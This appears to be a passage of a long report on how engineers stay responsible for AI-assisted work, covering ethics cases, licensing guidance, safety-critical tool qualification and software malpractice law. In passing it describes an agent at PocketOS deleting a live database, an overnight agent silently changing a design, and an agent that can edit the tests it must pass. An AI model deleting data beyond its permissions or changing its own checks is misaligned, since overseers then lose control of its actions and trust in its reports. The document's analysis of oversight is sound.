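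NSPE's Case 20-2, *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings*, doesn't mention AI, but it describes a situation quite similar to an engineer reviewing an AI agent's work. A public agency chose the repair method for each stretch of its underground utility lines, hired a consulting firm to draw the plans, and then asked the firm's engineer to seal them. The engineer was qualified to design the repairs and had reviewed the drawings. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review still thought sealing them would be unethical, because the engineer had made none of the engineering decisions and had never received the data on the condition of the lines.

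The NSPE board addressed AI directly in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A was less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review their drafts had just retired, so they used AI software for both jobs, which they had never used before.

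Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for the AI's phrases online to make sure they were not copied. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client found the report satisfactory apart from minor edits, though it seemed to have two authors. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

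The board came to three conclusions.

1. The use of AI for the report was partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent and had verified the text, but had put the client's private information into the software without permission and had left out technical citations.
2. Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. It became so because Engineer A failed to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans and sending them to the client.
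3. Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it.

The board's third conclusion is hard to reconcile with its preceding discussion. The board first reasoned that AI had fundamentally shaped both documents, and that this warranted disclosure under the section of NSPE's code on giving credit to others. But in the conclusion it compared AI with other design software, which engineers need not disclose, and only advised them to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. Disclosure is therefore the safer choice, but an engineer who did not disclose could cite the board's conclusion as a defence.

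This inconsistency seems to come from a question the board raised and never quite answered, which is whether AI is just another tool or something more. At one point the board compared using AI to directing an engineering intern, where the engineer sets guidelines and constraints and challenges the intern's recommendations. Checking the output may be enough with a tool, but an engineer also has to direct an intern's work as it develops. The choice between these comparisons matters more with an AI agent because it makes more of the decisions.

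### What licensing bodies have told engineers about AI

Regulators agree that the engineer remains fully responsible and that AI does not extend anyone's competence. They differ on whether AI needs more checking than other software.

Texas treats AI as an ordinary tool. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) allows engineers to use AI if they review its outputs to make sure they are complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles. The board decided that its existing rules were adequate without a new policy. Alberta's regulator, APEGA, takes a similar position. Its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) tells engineers to treat AI results the same way as results from software, calculators or lookup tables,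 and to confirm that they are accurate and appropriate.

The comparison with a lookup table somewhat understates the risk. A language model can give different answers to the same question and be wrong in a new way each time, whereas a printed table always gives the same answer and its errors remain fixed until someone finds them.

PEGNL, the engineering regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, acknowledges in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) that engineers often cannot inspect the internal logic of a tool built on a language model, and expects closer oversight and independent review to compensate. Engineers must test a tool on problems with known answers, which is a less demanding form of the tool qualification used in safety-critical industries. They must record which version they used and how they validated its results. If AI materially influences the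 work, they must tell the client, which is the opposite of NSPE's third conclusion. An engineer who ignores the guideline could face discipline, and could not defend themselves by blaming the software.

North Carolina's licensing board, NCBELS, goes further than the other American bodies. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require engineers to oversee all the data that goes into an AI system and to use only data they have verified. Engineers must also supervise the work in progress as well as the final product, keep records of inputs and outputs, and be able to reproduce the output without AI.

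NCEES has tried to align the American boards. In Position Statement 6.10, adopted in 2025, it tells engineers to oversee and validate "all critical processes" and to confirm AI outputs with independent checks before relying on them. It also urges each state board to write its own guidelines or rules. A position statement has no legal force unless a state gives it that force. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to Idaho's licensees for their awareness, noting in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) that it was not part of Idaho law or rule.

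Cortis, Edman and colleagues wrote *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* for Engineers Europe, a European federation of engineering bodies. They describe an engineer's authority to sign off work as personal and impossible to delegate to a tool. They sort uses of AI into three levels of risk. Tidying up a text needs only a basic review, a preliminary analysis needs a cross-check by a competent engineer, and anything that influences a design decision or a safety-critical element needs formal verification and an independent review. This approach is close to Smith's principle that care should grow with the potential for harm, and it is easier to apply than one rule for every use.

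The NCEES annual meeting in August 2026 probably changed little. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), published before the meeting, lists 96 motions, and none of their titles mentions AI or Statement 6.10. But many titles give only the number of the rule to be amended, and delegates could propose other motions at the meeting. The committee on law enforcement had planned a June webinar on AI in engineering that would cover how investigators could use AI.

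It is unclear whether any board has yet disciplined an engineer over the use of AI. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a presentation by an official of North Carolina's board, reports 164 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, sorted by who was accused and who complained. *Regulation in the AI Era* (Raybon, 2025), a newsletter column by the director of Florida's board, appeared alongside figures showing that Florida processed 192 complaints and issued 17 final orders in the year to June 2025, with two suspensions and no revocations.

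Neither state counts AI cases separately. If an engineer sealed an agent's plans without checking them, a board would probably charge the engineer with failing to maintain responsible charge, just as if a subcontractor had drawn the plans, so these totals could include such cases. Evans mentions a different misuse, in which people use AI to forge documents.

### Reproducing the output without AI

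North Carolina's requirement that engineers be able to reproduce an AI's output is the most unusual in this guidance. The opening section of the NCBELS guidelines requires the engineer to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". A later section, on data, requires that the engineer can fully understand and replicate the results and, "if necessary", reproduce them. Evans's slides state flatly that work must be reproducible without AI. Rule 56.0701(d) does not mention reproduction, so the requirement is the board's view of what responsible charge means when an engineer uses AI.

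Taken literally, the requirement that engineers be able to produce the same output by their own efforts would prevent them from sealing anything they could not calculate by hand. The words "any AI program" suggest a milder reading that allows conventional engineering software, but even that would rule out some useful work. For example, an agent might compare 10,000 layouts for a roof truss and pick the lightest one that is strong enough. No engineer could repeat that search without a similar program, and the agent itself might not arrive at the same truss twice.

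The board probably did not mean to forbid this. Engineers have long sealed computer analyses that nobody could redo by hand, and Case 90-6 accepted a form of computerised design in 1990. A more sensible reading is that the engineer must be able to confirm the result without relying on AI. An engineer can check a single truss fairly easily, even when finding the best of 10,000 would be hard.

Suppose the truss spans 20 metres, is 2 metres deep and carries a uniform load of 10 kilonewtons per metre. For a simply supported span, the bending moment at mid-span is *wL*²/8, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the span. That gives 10 × 20² / 8, or 500 kilonewton-metres. Dividing by the depth gives a force of about 250 kilonewtons in the top and bottom members at mid-span. If the agent's calculations show 120 kilonewtons, something is wrong, and the engineer can find out what by running the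 truss through ordinary structural software.

Such checks would have been enough at the Hyatt. An engineer who sketched the fourth-floor joint with two sets of rods would have seen that it now carried both walkways. Smith noted that putting the pieces together on a sketch or in one's head was standard practice, and that Duncan had done neither.

If an engineer confirms a result by recalculating it with the same wrong load, the answers will match and both will be wrong, which is a good reason for North Carolina's rule about verified data. Recalculation also doesn't reveal what a design has left out. The plans in Case 24-2 lacked required safety features, and an engineer could have recalculated every dimension on them without noticing. Finding an omission requires comparing the plans with a list of what they should contain. A second AI system might help, but a matching result from it would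 not meet North Carolina's requirement, and it could make the same mistakes as the first.

The literal reading protects an engineer's ability to design, which the workable one could let slip. An engineer who can check trusses but has forgotten how to design one may miss a poor choice that passes every calculation. The Texas and North Carolina boards already address this by telling engineers not to use AI on a project for which they lack established competence. So an engineer who uses AI to design a truss should be able to design one without it, though not necessarily the same one the AI produced.

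### Setting the goal and inspecting only the result

Raybon asked in the Florida newsletter whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm has produced, but did not answer. The question is hardest to answer when an agent has done the work. Suppose a licensed engineer tells an agent to design a footbridge that meets the state's code, leaves it running overnight, and spends the next morning going through the finished drawings and calculations. The engineer finds no errors and seals the drawings.

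Under NSPE's definition, the engineer was not in responsible charge because they did nothing between setting the goal and reviewing the finished documents. North Carolina's rule leads to the same conclusion, because the engineer exercised no authority over the work in progress. Case 20-2 also supports this conclusion, since someone other than the engineer chose the design.

The result is more mixed on a test that Tripp recommends, ten questions by Stacey Smith, a former member of North Carolina's board. The engineer does well on several of them because he or she set the criteria, can require changes and, we assume, is competent to design bridges. But the engineer was not involved from start to finish, and spent no time understanding the details while the work was under way. The questions about people are harder to apply, such as whether the engineer trained the individuals doing the work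 and whether he or she knows their capabilities and methods. The agent's developer trained the model, and what the engineer knows about it may be out of date after the next release.

The answer may not be a plain no. In Case 24-2, the AI software drafted the report and Engineer A checked it afterwards, yet NSPE's board found that the report had remained under Engineer A's direction and control. Engineer A was more involved than the bridge engineer, having observed the site for over a year, gathered the source material and refined the prompts. A report also consists largely of statements that someone can look up, while a set of plans contains hundreds of choices. Still, the board gave a thorough review more weight than NSPE's definition seems to allow.

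Under *Duncan*, custom is no defence against the statutes and rules that a state board applies. Even if overnight agents became normal, an engineer in North Carolina could not rely on common practice until the state board amended its rule. The ethics board, by contrast, could soften its position in response, as it did in 1990 because few engineers could meet the existing one.

The better argument is that responsible charge applies to the development of the work the engineer seals, not to each run of each program. An engineer directing the design of a bridge can ask an agent to size one beam, look only at the answer, and still be in charge of the bridge, much as with any other software. That position becomes harder to defend as the agent makes more of the engineering decisions, such as which loads to assume, what kind of structure to use and how to connect its parts. None of the rules or opinions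 specifies the point at which the engineer loses charge. For the footbridge, the agent made all of these decisions and the engineer saw them only at the end, so the engineer was fairly clearly not in responsible charge.

The engineer could fix this without watching every step. The agent could stop and present its choice of loads, structure and critical connections before developing them further, and the engineer could approve or reject each one and record the decision. Those records would also help the engineer meet the burden of proof that North Carolina places on its licensees. The agent's log would be weaker evidence because it wouldn't show what the engineer knew.

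Havens at least asked Duncan before it changed the rods, and showed the change on drawings it sent him for approval. An agent working overnight could make a similar change to get around a fabrication problem without marking it as a decision that needed an engineer. In the morning, the engineer would see a tidy drawing with two sets of rods and have no particular reason to ask whether the original design had only one.

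Responsible charge is even less useful when an agent acts directly on a live system, as the one at PocketOS did. It depends on a pause between finishing a design and building it, when an engineer can still refuse to seal. The PocketOS agent acted without submitting a design, so there was no such pause. To keep the authority to reject such work, a practitioner has to exercise it in advance, by requiring approval before the agent takes an irreversible action or by denying it the access to take one.

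## When engineers may trust a tool without checking its output

Licensing boards tell engineers to verify AI output, but engineers have long relied on some computed results without rechecking them. Safety-critical industries have formal rules for when engineers may skip the check. The failures of a sports arena in Connecticut and a gas platform in Norway show the danger of trusting a computer analysis too readily.

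### The Hartford roof and the Sleipner platform

Early on 18 January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center fell 25 metres to the arena floor under heavy snow. About 5,000 basketball fans had left a few hours earlier, and nobody was hurt. To save money, the engineers had designed the roof as an unusual form of space frame, a lattice of steel bars. They relied on a computer analysis to show that it was safe (Martin and Delatte, 2001, *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*).

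The engineers' computer model applied the roof loads only at the main joints and omitted the secondary bars, which in the finished roof braced the long top bars poorly against buckling. Lev Zetlin Associates, the firm that investigated for the city, found that the design overloaded the outer top bars by 852 percent on the east and west sides and by 213 percent on the north and south. The engineers had also underestimated the roof's own weight by about 20 percent. Other investigators disagreed about how the collapse began, but the firm concluded that a fuller model would have revealed the problem.

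Measurements taken before workers installed the roof deck could also have revealed the errors, because they showed the frame sagging twice as far as the analysis had predicted. The engineers replied that some discrepancy between theory and reality was normal. An outside review would probably have found the errors, but the city had waived the one it usually required for projects of that size.

The concrete base of the Sleipner A platform sank in a Norwegian fjord on 23 August 1991, while its builders were lowering it to prepare for attaching the deck. A wall between its hollow cells had given way, and the total loss was about $700 million. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) reported that the wall failed under about 65 metres of water, although the design calculations put its limit at 120 metres. It should have withstood 105 metres, the planned 70 metres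 multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5.

Two errors together produced this result. According to SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, the computer analysis underestimated the shear (the force tending to slice through the ends of the wall) by 47 percent. The design formulas then overestimated how much shear the wall could resist.

A short hand calculation would have exposed the first error. Water 65 metres deep exerts a pressure of about 640 kilonewtons per square metre. A horizontal strip of wall one metre high and *L* metres long therefore carries 640*L* kilonewtons, and by symmetry each end takes half, or 320*L*. An engineer who saw a computed shear little more than half as large would have known something was wrong. Collins and colleagues recommend such calculations however sophisticated the software is. Engineers designed the replacement using slide-rule-era methods, and most of it was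 built before the new computer results arrived.

The original engineers made some manual checks, but only at locations the software selected. It tested several thousand locations against several hundred combinations of loads and listed the critical locations for the engineers to examine. Because of the errors, the ends of the failed wall never appeared on the list. Similarly, a developer who reviews only the changes that an AI agent flags as risky will miss any risky change the agent fails to flag.

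### Five qualification levels in aviation

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, and a companion document, DO-330, covers the tools engineers use to make and check that software. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts both documents as one way, but not the only way, of meeting its airworthiness rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

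Tool qualification is the process that justifies trusting a tool's output without checking all of it. Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools, explains that a team must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to meet a DO-178C objective without verifying the output. Qualification aims to give the team at least as much confidence as the work the tool replaces would have given.

The team starts with the software's level, which depends on how much harm a failure could do. Level A covers software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, and the requirements become lighter down to level D. The team then decides which of three criteria describes its use of the tool:

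- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so the tool could introduce an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool could fail to detect an error, and the team also relies on its result to drop or reduce some other check.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could fail to detect an error, but the team relies on it only for the check it performs.

The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level, or TQL. TQL-1 is the most demanding.

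| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that checks source code against a coding standard normally falls under criterion 3. Criterion 2 is stricter for the most critical software because DO-178C relies on several overlapping checks, and a team using a tool under criterion 2 removes one of them (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*).

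At TQL-5, the team can qualify the tool without help from its vendor. The team writes down what it needs the tool to do, tests the tool in the setting where engineers will use it, and considers whether any known faults matter. TQL-4 also requires a description of every function in the tool and evidence that the tool performs as described. Qualifying a code generator under criterion 1 takes about as much effort as developing the aircraft software. Even then, the qualification holds only for a particular system, and another project can reuse the evidence unchanged only if it uses the same version of the tool in the same conditions.

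### Confidence levels in cars

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, gives more credit for checks elsewhere in the development process. Part 8 requires engineers to judge each tool's impact and how likely the process is to prevent or detect the tool's errors. In Analog Devices' summary, the impact is TI1 if engineers can argue that no malfunction of the tool could introduce a safety fault or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. For prevention and detection, TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium confidence, and TD3 anything less.

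These judgements determine a tool's confidence level (TCL), as Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* sets out. A tool gets TCL1 if it has no impact on safety (TI1), or if it has an impact (TI2) but the process will very probably catch its errors (TD1). TI2 with TD2 gives TCL2, and TI2 with TD3 gives TCL3. TCL1 tools need no qualification, while TCL3 tools need the most evidence.

A manufacturer can therefore avoid qualifying a tool by adding checks around it. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262*, analysed 37 tools used to develop car software. Under the existing process, 11 needed qualification. After the team added checks and restrictions, many as simple as inspecting log files, only one still did. Most of the researchers worked for Validas, which makes software for this kind of analysis, but the result follows directly from how the standard works.

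IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools into classes T1 to T3. T3 covers tools, such as compilers, that can introduce errors into the finished product. The standard classifies each tool in isolation, and, according to Slotosch and colleagues, a manufacturer cannot avoid qualifying a T3 tool by adding checks elsewhere.

### The same code generator, checked and unchecked

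Suppose engineers design level A flight control software as a diagram and use a code generator to turn it into source code. If they review and test all of the generated code as thoroughly as if a person had written it, they don't have to qualify the generator. If they skip that work, the generator falls under criterion 1 and they have to qualify it at TQL-1.

For a safety-critical function in a car, the generator would have a tool impact rating of TI2 whether or not its output is tested. Thorough testing of the output could justify an error detection rating of TD1, which would put the generator at tool confidence level TCL1, where no tool qualification is required. Without that testing or any other effective safeguard, it would be rated TD3 and TCL3.

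Under both standards, the less anyone checks a tool's output, the more evidence engineers must provide about the tool. In aviation, the required evidence also increases with the harm a failure could cause.

A qualified code generator gives engineers grounds to believe that the code matches the diagram, but not that the diagram is right. The Hartford roof could have collapsed even if the engineers had used a flawless structural program, because they had left important bars out of the model. The same problem arises when an AI agent perfectly carries out a mistaken instruction.

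### Where AI agents do not fit

The makers of a code generator qualify it by writing down every rule it uses to turn a diagram into code, then testing whether it follows those rules. Nobody can write such a list for an AI agent told to fix a login fault. Agents also work from much looser requirements, and they often add code that nobody specified, such as an extra error message or a workaround for an old bug. For level A software, DO-178C requires engineers to trace every piece of source code to a requirement, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) notes that code with no requirement behind it counts as a defect even if it works.

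Strict requirements seem to have served aviation well. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no commercial aircraft crash on record has been blamed on a failure in software certified under DO-178. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes challenge that claim, although the software involved largely did what its specification required, which was dangerous.

Unrepeatable output is often the first objection to qualifying a language model, but it may be the easiest to overcome. A developer can configure some models to give the same answer to the same prompt, so that a test can be repeated. But before trusting the model on a new task, an engineer needs to know how it will respond to a slightly different prompt, and repeating the same test does not show that.

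Frequent updates are a more practical obstacle. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that qualification is slow and expensive and that standards require it again for each new version. Conventional tools have this problem too. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that uses mathematical proof to look for errors, warns that every release that changes the program's capabilities may need requalification. Suppose that qualifying an agent takes as much work as checking 50 of its tasks by hand. Qualification then saves work only if engineers give the agent more than 50 tasks before the vendor changes the model. A company could keep using one version for longer, but it would miss improvements, including fixes for known faults.

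Finally, a code generator only reads a diagram and writes a file, whereas an agent can do anything its tools and credentials allow. By analogy with ISO 26262, the agent at PocketOS would have been rated TI2, because it could do serious harm, and TD3, because nothing reliably stopped a mistaken request from causing the deletion. Giving it a token with narrower permissions would have taken far less work than qualifying it. Slotosch and colleagues count such restrictions alongside checks.

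### New standards and independent checks

Regulators' work on machine learning mostly concerns models that run inside aircraft. EUROCAE is the European body that publishes aviation standards jointly with American bodies. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the forthcoming ED-324 as the first international standard for certifying AI built into aircraft and ground equipment. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but EUROCAE has since listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is also moving towards requirements for particular uses of AI.

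A standard for a model that helps fly an aircraft would not settle whether engineers may trust an agent that writes the aircraft's software. For now, they can use the agent as an unqualified tool and verify its work. A qualified tool can do some of this verification under the conditions Pothon lists: its checks must cover every objective that applies to the output, a single error must not be able to affect both tools, and the unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the qualified one. An agent that can edit the tests it must pass fails the last condition.

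*Generation and Verification* (2026) describes an assistant for car software development with a separate tool that lets developers run automotive rule checks themselves on demand. The assistant uses the same checks internally. Using the same checks is fine for coding rules, because the goal is to comply with them, but code can follow every rule and still do the wrong thing.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tested how much an independent check of an agent's work adds. An AI agent wrote three small services, such as a room booking system, along with its own tests. A second agent then wrote tests without seeing the first agent's conversation or tests. The researchers introduced 46 faults into reference versions of the services and ran both sets of tests, repeating the whole process five times. The first agent's tests detected 85.1 percent of the faults on average, and the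 second agent's detected 95.4 percent.

The second agent used the same model as the first. When Sion and April replaced it with a model from another company, the detection rate fell back to 85.1 percent. In this experiment, a fresh agent running the same model helped more than one running another company's model. But they compared only one pair of models, so the other model may have been worse at the job.

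The first agent's programs were all correct, so the experiment does not show how well either set of tests would catch an agent's own mistakes. The independent tests would also have wrongly blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs, mostly because of a flaw in the researchers' test software. After the researchers fixed the flaw, the tests would still have blocked 8 of them.

### What a clean record can prove

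Developers who use an agent every day may feel that its record of hundreds of tasks without trouble is better evidence than any standard could provide. Simple statistics show how strong that evidence is.

Suppose an agent fails on each task with probability *p*, independently of the other tasks. The probability of *n* tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

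(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a tool completes *n* tasks without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. This comes from solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, using the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. After 100 tasks without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 tasks if none fail and about 4,700 if one does.

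A failure rate of one in 1,000 may also be too high. A company that gives an agent 50 tasks a day would have a failure about every 20 days, which is tolerable for misspelled comments but not for deleted databases. In aviation, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on one aircraft. This helps explain why DO-178C requires so much evidence about how engineers developed the software.

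The calculation is also valid only if reviewers would have noticed any failure, and human reviewers miss errors too. A task counts as clean only if someone checked it properly, so a team must check a great deal of an agent's work before it can stop checking.

Even a carefully checked record loses value when conditions change. A model update may make an agent better on average but worse at something the old version did reliably, and the formula gives no way to apply the old trials to the new version. New tasks cause a similar problem, since 3,000 clean login fixes are weak evidence that an agent can safely move a live database. Sleipner's designers used software that others had developed for earlier platforms of the same type, but their design still failed.

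Tasks are rarely independent either. Suppose the 3,000 tasks came from 100 projects of 30 tasks each, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 770 independent tasks, and the upper bound rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 260.

Correlated errors can also undermine a second check. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one task in 100, and a reviewing agent would miss one in ten of those errors if the two agents failed independently. One task in 1,000 would then contain an undetected error. But if both agents tend to misread instructions in the same way, the reviewer might miss half of the errors, which would leave an undetected error in one task in 200. Sion and April cite a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, which found that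 even independently developed programs tend to fail in correlated ways.

DO-330 offers a cautious way to use a tool's track record. As Pothon describes it, a team can qualify a checking tool at TQL-5, keep running its other checks and record what they find. If some of those checks never find an error, the team can propose dropping them and use the record to help qualify the tool at TQL-4. A company could do something similar with a coding agent, removing one check at a time for one narrow kind of task and restoring it whenever the model changes. For irreversible actions, the company would have to build the record on disposable copies of its systems, and the results would apply to the live system only as far as the copies resembled it.

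## Whether a software developer owes a professional's duty of care

Responsible charge and tool qualification define how much engineers should check in a few kinds of work. For most commercial software, that depends on negligence law. The relevant questions are whether the developer owes a duty of care at all, who can rely on that duty, and whether a court compares the developer with a reasonably careful person or with the members of a skilled profession. People often confuse these questions. A driver owes other road users a duty without belonging to any profession, and a developer could be in the same position.

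American courts often consult the Restatements of Torts. These are summaries of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The Restatements are not statutes, and states differ in how closely they follow them.

Under section 7 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, including damage to property, ordinarily has to take reasonable care. A court can remove or limit this duty only in exceptional kinds of case, for a stated reason of principle or policy. Suppose a developer has an agent update the software that controls a car park barrier, and the barrier comes down on a cyclist. The developer very probably owed the cyclist a duty, although the two had never met and had no contract. Choi (2024), a law professor, notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that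 defendants seldom contest duty in negligence cases, but adds that some courts might find no duty towards distant victims whom nobody could have foreseen.

Under section 12, a jury considers any skill or knowledge the defendant has beyond what most people have, so it would expect more of an experienced database engineer than of a hobbyist. Under section 13, following common practice is evidence of care, and departing from it in a way that increases the risk is evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive.

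Section 299A of the older Second Restatement requires people who provide services in "a profession or trade" to use the skill and knowledge that members in good standing normally have, unless they have claimed to have more or less. The section covers far more than doctors and lawyers. According to Choi's *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, in Communications of the ACM, the Second Restatement recommends including pilots, electricians and plumbers. A freelance developer would easily belong on that list.

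Doctors and lawyers also get what Choi calls customary care. A jury may decide only whether they followed a practice that their profession accepts, not whether that practice was itself careless. Judges use "professional standard" for both customary care and the normal skill that section 299A requires, which makes the cases on software harder to follow.

### Why financial loss is harder to recover than injury

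Under the economic loss rule, a person who suffers only financial loss usually cannot recover it in negligence. The cyclist can claim for a broken wrist and the resulting medical bills and lost wages, but a shop that loses a day's takings because the barrier has shut its customers out usually cannot recover them.

Courts give two main reasons for the rule. First, a single mistake can cause financial losses to many people, so liability could be almost unlimited. If a database is deleted, a rental business might lose its bookings, a traveller a hotel deposit and the hotel its dinner trade. Second, businesses can agree by contract who will bear such losses, and judges are reluctant to change that agreement afterwards. The second reason applies fairly well to the rental businesses that used PocketOS, since they could in principle have negotiated terms about lost data. It applies poorly to a traveller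 who had never heard of PocketOS, but the traveller's claim would probably still fail for the first reason.

American courts have not settled whether deleted data counts as the customer's property. If it does, the deletion is property damage and the economic loss rule should not apply. If the data is mere information, the cost of recreating it is a financial loss.

*Computer Malpractice* (Kaner, 1996) describes a case similar to the one at PocketOS. An employee of Wang Laboratories, trying to repair a clinic's computer, used and corrupted its last backup disk, and the clinic lost five years of medical and accounting records. Wang's contract limited the damages, but under Louisiana law the limit would not have applied to gross negligence. In 1991 a federal appeals court decided that the clinic had not proved gross negligence. By Kaner's account, the court still allowed a claim for ordinary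 negligence. The contract still limited the damages the clinic could win on that claim.

Choi lists several exceptions to the economic loss rule. A minority of courts allow claims for financial loss where they can keep the group of claimants small, and some have allowed claims over data breaches. Professional malpractice is the most relevant exception here. Under the Third Restatement's volume on economic harm, a professional who serves a client carelessly can be liable for the client's purely financial loss. This gave customers of failed computer systems a good reason to argue that programmers were professionals.

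### The computer malpractice cases

The argument failed in its first important test. As Boggs recounts in *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register*, Chatlos, a maker of telecommunications equipment, wanted a computer system for six functions, including payroll and order entry. NCR studied its needs and assured it that a particular system would perform these functions. Several never worked. In 1979 a federal court in New Jersey held NCR liable for breach of contract, but refused in a footnote to create a new tort of computer malpractice. The judge found no sound precedent for the claim and wrote that an activity does not attract greater liability "simply because" it is technically complex and important to business.

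Thirteen years later, the same court, the US District Court for the District of New Jersey, gave fuller reasons in *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992). The case concerned a custom billing and accounting system for which the hospital paid more than $20,000 a month. The system had many faults, and the hospital eventually replaced it and disconnected the line. The supplier sued for breach of contract, and the hospital responded with claims that included malpractice.

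Judge Wolin had to predict what New York's courts would do, so he relied on their description of a profession, which includes long formal training, a licence, a code of ethics well above the standards of the marketplace, a system of discipline and a duty to put social responsibility before money. He reasoned that clients place unusual trust in people bound in these ways, and that this trust justifies the higher standard. Computer consultants had no such licence or code, so their clients could rely only on contract and ordinary tort law. He dismissed the malpractice claim but let most of the hospital's contract claims continue.

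A consultant had told this hospital that, of the three suppliers it was considering, this one suited its needs least. This makes the case a less than ideal example for the objection that a hospital cannot inspect custom software and has to trust its supplier whether or not anyone holds a licence.

Two cases went the other way, at least in part. In *Data Processing Services, Inc. v. L.H. Smith Oil Corp.* (Indiana Court of Appeals, 1986), a programming firm had agreed to build an accounting system for a petroleum company. The trial judge found that the firm lacked the necessary skill and knew it. The appeal court thought that hiring a programmer was more like consulting a lawyer or a doctor than buying "seed corn, soap, or cam shafts". It held that people who offer their services in a trade or profession implicitly promise the skill and diligence that its well-informed members ordinarily have.

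Kaner calls this the only decision that unambiguously recognises computer malpractice. That seems too strong, because the court was upholding a judgment for breach of contract. But the implied promise matters for work with AI agents, because a developer who takes on a database migration that only the agent knows how to carry out may have promised the client skill that he or she lacks.

The other case, the Eighth Circuit's *Diversified Graphics, Ltd. v. Ray J. Groves* (1989), involved an accounting firm. A clothing manufacturer had hired Ernst & Whinney to help it find a computer system that its staff could run with little training, but the system it got was hard to operate and did not meet its needs. The jury put the loss from negligence at $150,000 and the firm's share of the fault at 55 percent, which produced a judgment of $82,500. The Eighth Circuit agreed that a professional standard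 applied, because the client had paid for the firm's superior knowledge of computer systems.

Wolin distinguished this decision on the ground that accountants are already professionals. That distinction is weak, since the firm was advising on computers, not accounts. In 1992, however, a New York court rejected a malpractice claim over the same firm's computer consulting. The *Diversified* judges also said the firm had failed to act "reasonably in light of its superior knowledge", which sounds much more like section 12 than like the deference doctors receive.

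Kaner counted between one and five successful American computer malpractice suits by 1996, depending on the definition used. Choi wrote in 2021 that every court to consider the question had refused to recognise software developers as professionals. Developers could still be sued for ordinary negligence. In *Invacare v. Sperry* (1984), for example, a court in Ohio accepted that computer malpractice did not exist but let a customer argue that no reasonable person would have recommended the system Sperry supplied.

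### Licensing and professional status

Under Wolin's reasoning, software engineers could become professionals in law by obtaining the licence they lacked. In 1998 Texas became the first state to recognise software engineering as a branch of licensed engineering. ACM opposed the idea. Its council decided in 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In 2000 it added that the engineering licence, designed with civil engineers in mind, did not suit software work and would give the public false assurance of competence. ACM also left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society that had become closely associated with licensing. The national licensing exam that eventually followed attracted few candidates and ended in 2019.

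ACM was therefore asking the public to regard computing as a profession while opposing one of the main things courts look for in a profession. Its opposition was defensible, because an exam is of little use if experts disagree about what a competent practitioner must know. Even an exam might not have changed the law. As Choi points out in Communications of the ACM, many occupations have adopted exams and codes of ethics without persuading judges to treat them like medicine.

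The lack of a licence does not prove carelessness either. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court refused to let a jury infer negligence merely because the defendant had treated a patient without a medical licence. The patient still had to prove that the treatment was careless. A claimant would likewise have to prove what an unlicensed developer did wrong when supervising an agent.

Kaner warned that people who claim to be professional engineers can be sued for engineering malpractice even if they have no licence. He had listed a "quality engineer" certificate on his stationery until he found that California made it a crime for unregistered people to use that title.

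### When everyone reviews lightly

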